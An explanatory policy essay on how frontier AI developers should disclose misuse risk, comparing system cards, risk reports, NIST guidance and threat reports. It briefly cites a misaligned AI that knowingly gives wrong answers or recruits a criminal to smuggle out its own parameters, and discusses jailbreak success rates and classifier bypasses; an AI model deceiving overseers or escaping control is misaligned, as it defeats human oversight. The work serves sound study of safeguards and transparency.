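# Transparency about the misuse of frontier AI: what developers should publish and how they should collect the evidence

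## What is misuse risk, and who can see it?

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. People mostly use the term when discussing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can draft letters, write software and explain laboratory methods, so they can help a swindler, a hacker or a propagandist as readily as anyone else. The few companies that train these models usually also run them for customers, so these developers hold most of the records of what people ask the models to do. What everyone else knows about misuse therefore depends largely on what developers choose, or are legally required, to disclose.

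### Misuse, safeguards and uplift

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US Department of Commerce, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. Risk here combines the probability of the harm and its size.

Other kinds of harm from AI involve no ill-intentioned user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts harms partly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions. In misuse, it is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model's help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong. In a mistake, there is no adversary. For example, an AI agent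 running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The distinction matters in practice because account checks and bans work against a malicious customer but don't fix a badly tested grid controller. The categories can overlap, as in the paper's example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own parameters.

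Their definition of misuse also requires that the user act against the developer's wishes. Read strictly, this excludes cases where a developer willingly helps a government client with unlawful surveillance. A wider definition works better for disclosure, one that counts as misuse any deliberate use of a model, by a person or group, to cause harm or prepare to cause it. Misuse can also happen inside the company, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers of the riskiest models log their own employees' use.

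A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or stops misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (automatic filters that label a request or conversation as harmful or harmless), check who their customers are and close accounts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's 2025 draft described such measures as often brittle, since a model that refuses a request will often comply if someone rewords it.

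Uplift means how much more harm someone can do with a model than with the other tools available to them. Developers differ on which other tools to use as the baseline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes the baselines that developers had set for themselves by December 2025. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses a third baseline. It defines "marginal risk" as the risk a model adds to that already posed by existing models or other technologies. Once several companies sell models that write persuasive fraud emails, each new model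 adds little to what the others already offer, even if all of them together add a lot to what a fraudster could do in 2021. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "no significant uplift" unless the developer names its baseline.

### A fraud in five stages

Suppose a fraudster wants the accounts clerk of a building firm to pay £80,000 into the wrong bank account. He signs up with a developer and has its model write emails in the style of the firm's finance director, then a script for a phone call, which he reads out through a voice-cloning program. The clerk pays. The developer runs its model on computers rented from a cloud company, which also sells access to the model to its own customers.

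The case passes through five stages, and at each of them different people can see different things.

| Stage | Developer | Cloud host | Victim | Police | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability: the model can write a convincing impersonation | Its own test results, including those for unreleased models | How much computing power the developer rents | Nothing | Whatever the developer publishes or shares | Published results, and anyone's own trials of a released model |
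| 2. Attempt: the fraudster asks for the emails | The request, the account, any refusal | The customer's payment details, if it sold the access | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone refers the case | Nothing |
| 3. Help: the model supplies usable text | The answer and the fraudster's follow-up questions | As at stage 2 | Nothing | As at stage 2 | Nothing |
| 4. Completed attack: the clerk pays | Usually nothing | Perhaps a fake website on its servers | The emails, the call, the account number | A complaint, if the firm makes one | Perhaps a news story |
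| 5. Harm: the firm loses the money | Usually nothing | Nothing | The loss, less what the bank recovers | Losses that victims report | Official totals |

At the first stage, outsiders can learn something about a released model without its developer's cooperation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the signals that reach regulators this way, including users' reports and researchers' analyses. A model that a company uses only internally produces no such signals, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Even developers can be unsure what their models can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a cheap test may suggest a dangerous ability that a more realistic test then fails to confirm.

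When the fraudster makes his attempt, the developer can see his words but has to guess his purpose. A security trainer testing whether the firm's staff fall for fake emails would ask for much the same text. The fraudster can also ask for something that looks harmless, such as a polite reminder about an overdue invoice in the style of an attached letter. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that the line between misuse and legitimate use can be ambiguous. A developer's count of attempts is therefore a count of what its filters and reviewers labelled as attempts, which includes some legitimate requests and misses some real attempts.

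The developer may also be unable to see the misuse at all. Some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. The fraudster could also download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run on their own machine, and then no company would see the conversation. The UK government pointed out in the same guidance that developers of such models have less oversight of how people use them.

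If the developer keeps the conversation, it can read exactly what the model contributed at the third stage. It cannot tell from the log whether this gave the fraudster any uplift, because the log has no record of the email he would have written without the model. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, harm to the public often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. This fraudster also needed a bank account that he could empty quickly, a lookalike web address and a clerk with the authority to pay. If the developer bans him after the second email, it does not know whether he gave up, moved to a competitor's model or finished the job by hand.

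Once the payment is made, the victim holds most of the new evidence. The clerk has the emails, the caller's number and the details of the receiving account, which the developer normally doesn't see. But the clerk probably doesn't know that a model was involved. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which participants mistook a model's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. So the firm knows about a fraud, and the developer may know about a suspicious conversation, but nobody knows the two are connected until someone compares the emails with the developer's log, if it still exists.

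The harm may be smaller than the payment if the bank freezes the money in time, or larger if the firm cannot pay its suppliers. The police learn of the fraud when the victim reports it, but many victims do not, and Bengio and colleagues give embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons. *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) reports that the FBI put Americans' losses from AI-related crime in 2025 at more than $893 million. A figure like this leaves out frauds that nobody reported and frauds in which nobody noticed the AI, and it may include some that would have succeeded just as well without AI. It also doesn't show which developer's model was involved or whether a safeguard failed.

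The main argument for disclosure is that developers have evidence governments lack about what models can do, how people try to misuse them and how much the models help, while victims have evidence about attacks and losses that developers lack. Bengio and colleagues count the gap between developers and governments among the basic obstacles to policy, since much of what developers know about safety problems and internal test results stays unpublished, some of it for legitimate reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, argued that companies should publish more, under rules that let others verify their safety claims, and that a system for reporting adverse events should collect the harms that appear after release. A developer's statement that it has seen little harm is weak evidence of little harm,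 because most of the harm happens where the developer cannot see it.

### The documents and their readers

Developers disclose what they know in several kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy on how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. A system card is released with a particular model and describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how large the remaining risk from its models is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours regular risk reports because they can cover models that the company uses internally and has not released. A threat report is a developer's account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own service, such as the one Anthropic published in September 2026. An incident report, often made to a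 public authority, describes a single event, including what happened, when, to whom, and which model was involved.

These documents cover the five stages unevenly. Frameworks and system cards deal mainly with ability, and threat reports with attempts and the model's help. Incident reports can cover the attack and the harm if someone connects the harm to a model. In a risk report, the developer has to reason from the first stage to the last, with the least evidence about the last two.

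Readers also want different things. In the invented case, defenders (the bank and the security teams of other building firms) need the lookalike web address and the account number the same day. Researchers want to know how common such requests are and whether the number is rising. Other developers want to know how the fraudster got past the classifier so that they can test their own. In government, the police need the fraudster's name, while regulators need to know whether the safeguards worked as the developer described. Ordinary users may care most about who can read their own conversations. The UK government's 2023 guidance accordingly proposed giving the fullest version to government authorities, a more limited one to other AI companies, selected material to independent evaluators and customers, and general summaries to the public.

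That guidance came out on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. It described nine processes, including one for monitoring misuse, and was not binding. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that six companies published safety policies for the summit. In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve developers that had published one. Legislators began to turn these promises into legal duties, first in the European Union and California. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework.

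### Three aims that conflict

Anyone deciding what to disclose about misuse should tell the public how large the danger is, protect users' privacy, and avoid revealing anything useful to attackers.

To find out how often fraudsters use its model, a developer has to examine conversations, most of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong. The UK government observed that investigators of a severe case may need logs from several months earlier, but that keeping logs for a long time may intrude disproportionately on privacy. Publishing more detail informs the public but can weaken security. If the developer publishes the wording that got past its classifier, researchers can check whether the repair works, but the next fraudster can try the same wording on a competitor's model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to share as much about safeguards as possible without making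 them ineffective, but leaves them to decide how much that is. Privacy and security also conflict, since identity checks make it harder for a banned fraudster to return under another name but require honest customers to give up their anonymity.

Developers also have trade secrets and reputations to protect. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows signatories to withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Readers who find a gap in a published report usually cannot tell which ground applies, or whether the company just wanted to avoid embarrassment. Under the same commitments, signatories should therefore still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including their home governments,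 and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests non-public reports to regulators or to independent evaluators such as METR.

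## What should a developer publish about a model's dangers and safeguards?

Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports mostly describe what someone could do with a model and which safeguards are meant to prevent it. Readers have to judge these claims before much harm has happened, and a vague claim is hard to prove wrong later.

For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a chapter on each of four catastrophic risks. Two are misuse risks: people making known chemical or biological weapons, and people developing new ones. Each chapter covers the threat, the models it concerns, their abilities, the safeguards and an overall rating. Anthropic considers both the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

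None of the four chapters is about hacking or fraud. Anthropic explains that it chose a few of the most severe risks and deals with other concerns elsewhere. Its ratings therefore don't cover misuse in general.

### Scenarios and tests

A useful threat scenario is specific enough to test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft on misuse risk gives it four parts: the malicious task, the person or group attempting it, the way they would use the model, and how harm would follow. For the fraud on the building firm, the scenario would be a lone swindler who uses the model to write emails and a call script, but still has to find a bank account and a lookalike web address himself. A reader can then work out which tests are relevant, such as whether the model can imitate a particular person's style, and which steps a bank could block. A warning that the model "could assist with fraud" is too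 vague for any test result to contradict.

The institute also asks developers to record how they chose their scenarios and why they consider the list adequate. Readers can then look for missing scenarios, which are likely with a general-purpose model.

Developers should also publish the results of tests of ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives unusually full biology results. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two longer tasks about obtaining a virus, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for a notable result. A reader can infer that the model knows more than most specialists about the questions asked, but multiple-choice questions are weak evidence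 of whether it could guide a beginner through months of failed laboratory work.

Readers need the human comparison to interpret a score. Without it, a score of 0.58 could be alarming or trivial, and so could "strong performance on virology tasks". Small differences between models deserve less attention. When Anthropic updated the virology test, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed although neither model had changed.

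Readers also need to know which version of the model the developer tested, with what tools and for how long, and what flaws the developer found in the test. Anthropic ran several biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make the model refuse, because refusals would look like inability. Even this version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions. Anthropic also plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade the screening of gene-synthesis companies, because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and pass designs that would not.

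Anthropic's summary compares the model's hacking ability mainly with that of earlier Claude models and finds it the strongest so far. That shows the ability is increasing, but a bank's security team would rather know what a moderately skilled criminal can now do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, comes closer to answering that question. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber ability "Critical", meaning that a suitably equipped Astra can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction. To judge that rating, a reader would want to know which systems OpenAI tested, how well their owners had protected them, and how much each successful attack cost.

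### Uplift

Test scores alone do not reveal uplift. The most direct way to measure it is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with only the other available tools, then compare the results. These trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic says it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier.

The September card relies mainly on expert judgement. Specialists in biological and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the spread of ratings is more informative than an average.

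Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. This suggests that the model makes up for much of a generalist's missing expertise. The exercise is weaker evidence than a trial, though, because every team had the model and the participants were guessing how they would have done without it.

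The same kind of evidence appears in Anthropic's November card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic had published only the time estimate, the model would have looked much more dangerous.

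A finding of "no significant uplift" can also leave unclear who the users were. In the September tests, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, such as wrong orders of magnitude and figures that turned out to be guesses, while others carried them forward. An average over novices and experts would not show this difference, nor would a study that recruited only one of the two groups.

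### Safeguards, and how often they fail

Developers usually sell a model in more than one form. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, with looser limits. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. The statement "Our models have robust safeguards" could be true of Fable, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the safeguards on Claude Security or on direct access to Mythos. Even a detailed card can be unclear about which safeguards apply. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none.

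Developers should also describe the dangers and safeguards of older models still in use. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had enhanced protections, including real-time classifiers, while Sonnet 4, a less capable model also in wide use, had only a lighter set. Readers could see that someone blocked on Opus 4.6 might switch to Sonnet 4, and could ask whether Sonnet 4 was too weak for that to matter.

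OpenAI describes three layers of protection against hacking: training the model to refuse, running classifiers alongside it, and looking for abuse afterwards to disrupt it. A list like this is useful if the developer also states where each layer operates. For example, a developer has no stored conversations to search under zero data retention.

A developer should also publish what happened when people tried to get past its safeguards. A jailbreak is a wording or technique that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". That is good evidence about that technique, but not about techniques nobody has reported yet. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting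 through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may ban the account long before the hundredth, so readers need to know about the bans as well as the blocking rate.

A better measure of protection against a determined attacker is how long skilled testers need to find a jailbreak that works on many different harmful requests. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks for the information needed to interpret such a result, including the testers' goal, expertise and access to the model, how long they had, and how far they succeeded. In the September card, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on the definition of "critical" and on how hard people looked.

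Classifiers also fail when they block honest users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Biologists can infer from this figure that they will face far fewer blocks, but it doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through. To show that, a developer has to publish the share of harmful test requests that the classifier misses, before and after the change.

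Three weeks later Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5. On its own, that sentence doesn't make clear whether Anthropic meant the safeguards at launch or the loosened ones. Publishing a version number and date for each safeguard would make this clear without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Uncertainty and the decision to release

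Anthropic sets two thresholds for a model's biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic says it cannot be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, so it treats the model as if it does and applies the matching safeguards. Readers can see from this that the safeguards don't depend on resolving that uncertainty, which they couldn't learn from a general statement such as "We take a cautious approach."

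A developer that doubts its own test should say what better evidence it plans to collect and what it will assume in the meantime. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people. That seems fair, but readers still have no usable measure of how much the model would help a propagandist.

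The hardest thing to find in these documents is what evidence would have changed the developer's decision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold because it has few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration, and makes mistakes that only experts catch. These grounds are reasonable, but every model has weaknesses, and a company that decides after testing which ones matter can always find a reason to place its model below the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is also below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have put it over the threshold. A developer could answer this before testing, for example by committing to treat a model as over the threshold if teams of generalists score above a stated level for feasibility.

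Readers may also misunderstand what happens when a model crosses a threshold. After rating Astra Critical, OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model broadly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among those protections. A developer should state whether crossing a threshold blocks release or only requires more safeguards, and what evidence about the safeguards would have made it hold the model back.

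### What NIST's draft asks for

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the most detailed American guidance on this subject, the voluntary NIST AI 800-1. The institute published the second draft in January 2025, and the public could comment on it until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

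The draft has three practices on disclosure. Developers should regularly publish a transparency report on misuse risks and how they manage them. It should include:

- the methods and results of tests before and after release
- the safeguards, and how they differ between the channels through which people reach the model
- training data that bears on misuse, such as what the developer filtered out
- how the company makes its release decisions
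- what other companies that build on the model should do

They should also give more detail to other developers and to companies that build on the model, and should report incidents of misuse.

Much of the substance is in the records that the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines suggest keeping for each step of risk management. For tests, these include a description detailed enough for someone else to repeat them and an analysis of how the tasks relate to real harm. For a release, they include the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable and concrete steps to take if the safeguards prove inadequate. They also include a comparison of the developer's past predictions with what happened after earlier models came out. Publishing this comparison would be particularly useful because it would build a track record that readers could use to judge the developer's next claim that a risk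 is low. But the institute presents these records as material for internal use or for sharing, and a company could follow much of the draft without making them public.

Critics broadly welcomed the guidance but asked for more. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, argued that vague or high-level documents easily fail their readers (CDT, 2025). It wanted the institute to explain the purpose of each document, and it wanted developers to consult the intended readers while writing it. It also asked for independent experts at every stage, including social scientists who study how criminals behave, because a developer's employees have a strong interest in the result. It wanted the guidance to state more clearly that monitoring after release must respect users' privacy.

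In an earlier comment on the first draft, CDT and Data & Society, a research institute, said that when another company adapts a model, the developer's tests may not apply to the adapted product and the developer's safeguards may not survive. The two groups therefore wanted developers to explain how robust their measurements and protections are, and how they decide what level of risk is tolerable.

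Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also commented on the first draft. They asked that developers provide fuller transparency reports, report some information directly to the government, and have a policy setting out what they will share and with whom. For the most capable models, they recommended a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The second draft partly meets this recommendation by asking for the basis of each release decision.

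The safety case seems the most valuable of these additions. A company can disclose every item on a list without explaining why its virology scores, classifier tests and bans add up to an acceptable risk. A safety case sets out that reasoning, which makes a missing step easier to see. CDT's request for independent experts matters for the same reason, because when the company selling the model writes the whole argument, someone else needs to check it for gaps. Anthropic brought in several outside groups for the September tests but ran most of the tests itself.

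### Three disclosures compared

The table compares what the two companies disclosed about the misuse risk they treated as most serious in each case.

| Item | Anthropic, risk report, February 2026 | Anthropic, system card, September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra documents, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All, including those used only internally | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
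| Leading scenario | Small groups make known weapons; better-resourced ones develop new weapons | The same two weapons scenarios | Attacks on many well-protected computer systems |
| Ability | Opus 4.6 has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, but gives well-resourced teams no uplift towards new weapons | May help novices with known weapons; does not replace rare experts | First OpenAI model to reach "Critical" |
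| Safeguards by product | Stronger for Opus 4.6, lighter for Sonnet 4 | Strict for Fable, looser for vetted users of Mythos | Refusals, classifiers, later detection of abuse |
| Uncertainty | "Substantial" for new weapons | Cannot be sure whether the model passes CB-1 | In August, could not rule out "Critical" |
| Remaining risk or outcome | "Very low but not negligible" for known weapons | "Low, but still not negligible" for known weapons | Broad release with stronger protections |
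| Timing | Every three to six months | With each release | Warning before release, then a card that OpenAI revises |

OpenAI's "Critical" rating describes what Astra can do, whereas Anthropic's "low" rating describes the danger the company believes remains after its safeguards are applied. The two ratings therefore cannot show which company's model is riskier.

Even within one company, risk ratings can be loosely defined. Anthropic's rating for known weapons went from "very low" in February to "low" in September. The change might reflect more capable models, but Anthropic also summarized all four of its February ratings, including this one, as "low". If developers published a definition of each rating, ideally with a rough range of probabilities, readers could tell whether the risk had changed or only the wording.

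### With each release, or on a calendar?

Developers have mostly published when they release a model, for good reasons. Release is when people outside the company gain access, and when customers and independent researchers most need the information. Requiring publication at release also gives outsiders some leverage, because a company that can't sell a model until it publishes a model card has a strong reason to finish the card.

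*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* supports the opposing view, that developers should report at regular intervals and cover everything they run. Employees may have been using a model for some time before its card appears. Anthropic said in February that it had deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. A disgruntled employee, or someone who stole the parameters, could misuse a model that has no card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly includes notes on unreleased models.

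Developers may also rush the work to meet a release date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, and the next day Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected an outside group's findings. Both errors were small and unrelated to misuse. They are weak evidence that deadlines damage the tests themselves, but they show that people were still checking the document when it was published.

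A stronger objection to relying on cards is that safeguards change between model releases. Anthropic's July classifier and its August reduction in biology blocks both changed what Fable 5 would do, but there was no new model to prompt a new card. A developer can deal with this by revising the existing card. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes in the Astra card and added an appendix on 29 September about always-on agents built on the model.

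Regular reports go out of date too. Anthropic's February report focused on Opus 4.6, and by April the company was describing Mythos Preview as "a striking leap" on many tests. If reports come out every three to six months, customers could be using a much more capable model well before the next one.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report that covers all its models and safeguards in depth, and a system card with each new model that explains how the model changes the latest assessment. This is better than either document alone, because Anthropic doesn't have to finish the risk report by a launch date and customers still get the test results on launch day. It still leaves a gap when something important happens between publications.

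A developer can warn of a model's dangers before its system card is finished, as OpenAI did with Astra. By 8 August, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It later disclosed that it had paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August. An early warning gives defenders time to prepare, though it inevitably contains less evidence than a finished card. Developers could commit to issuing one whenever a model may have crossed a threshold, even if only employees are using it, and whenever they substantially weaken a safeguard.

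## What do developers report about misuse that has happened?

A threat report describes what particular people did, or tried to do, with a developer's model before the developer closed their accounts. OpenAI has published such reports since early 2024 and Anthropic since March 2025. They contain much of the detailed public evidence about misuse of frontier models, and readers can judge that evidence better if they know how the companies produce it.

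### From a lead to a publication

The lead that starts an investigation may come from the developer's own filters or from outside. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one of the company's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, and that investigators then looked into who had sent it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI in turn tipped off Anthropic about suspicious political activity in Kenya, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts. Readers learn something about a developer's safeguards when it discloses the source of a lead, because an outside tip suggests that the developer's own detection had missed the activity.

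Investigators next look for other accounts run by the same people. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in rotation to write fake news. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single account belonging to a French advertising firm. The developer's own records are little help once the material is published elsewhere, so investigators also search the open web. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, were copies. Outside reporting supports part of OpenAI's report. In *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that researchers say the institute falsely listed them as affiliates.

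Investigators then try to determine who was behind the accounts. They seldom have proof, so they state how confident they are. Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. It has only low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. OpenAI found one campaign reposting images from another and called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Such wording is useful, but Anthropic does not define its confidence levels, so a reader cannot tell whether "high" means 80% or 99%.

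The developer then bans the accounts, but a ban often does less than the word "disrupted" implies. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop it further, but the platform runs on the service's own computers with a different model. After Anthropic banned the reseller behind the virus grant application, the operator was back within days. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) likewise describes a propaganda operation that OpenAI had already written about a year earlier.

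Developers also share their findings with authorities, other companies and sometimes victims. Anthropic says it contacted victims of a data-theft gang linked to the ShinyHunters collective. For most of its other cases, it says only that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so readers can't tell whether anyone warned a particular victim.

Developers usually publish a case as their last step, often months after they observe the misuse. Anthropic observed one network of dating apps in April and published the case in September. A delay can protect an investigation, but defenders who depend on the public report get old information.

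### Three publishers

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven parts: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Most of the actors have a number beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Several parts list trends before the cases. Collecting the cases in one report lets readers see connections between them. For example, resellers of stolen or fraudulent access appear in the parts on hacking, fraud, biology and distillation.

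OpenAI also used to publish collections of cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, has seven. Since June the company has published several cases individually, which lets it release each one when it is ready. The headings vary between reports, and those in the August case were the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. Separating AI from non-AI activity is particularly helpful. In the Burke Institute case, readers can see that ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the institute's website, while the site's articles, and its index that flattered Russia's "sovereignty", came from elsewhere.

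OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns that hid behind invented organisations or people. In "Dark Clark", as OpenAI calls it, Russian operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They appear to have controlled a research centre through a fake persona, Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did their research in good faith. In "Bogus Bylines", Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets.

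Google Threat Intelligence Group published editions of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 8 September and 16 November. Both cover misuse of AI tools that Google does not run, as well as misuse of its own model, Gemini. In November the group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work on their own. Investigators who study attacks from the victim's side can find misuse that no developer has in its logs, including misuse of open-weight models. But readers who want to know how people misuse Gemini have to check which tool the attackers used in each case.

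### How far an influence operation spreads

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) proposed to compare operations while they are still running.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example from the 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Posts praising a Kenyan minister (Anthropic) |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | The 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) |
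| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the lower end (OpenAI) |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the material | "Bogus Bylines" (OpenAI) |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" (OpenAI) |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None |

The scale measures spread because outsiders can observe it. Nimmo considers it impractical to measure changes of opinion during a live operation, and investigators often don't know what the operators wanted. In 2016 a Russian "troll farm" organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people joined one and about 60 the other, and nobody was hurt, although the operation looked like an alarming success when the story came out. A high category therefore indicates potential influence. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026)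 sets a stricter standard, arguing that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise.

The October ratings illustrate the difference. "Bogus Bylines" reached Category 4 by getting into news outlets, but its articles often drew few comments. For "Dark Clark", *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes evidence such as fact-checks and official denials. During protests in May, for example, a fake recording helped spread a rumour that the Bolivian government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government denied it. The denial is good evidence that the rumour reached people in government, but much weaker evidence that many residents believed it.

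The rating also applies to the whole campaign, so it is little guide to how much the model contributed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, although Antoniuk notes that they did use it for fake leaked documents. ChatGPT may therefore have done little to make this the most successful influence operation OpenAI has reported.

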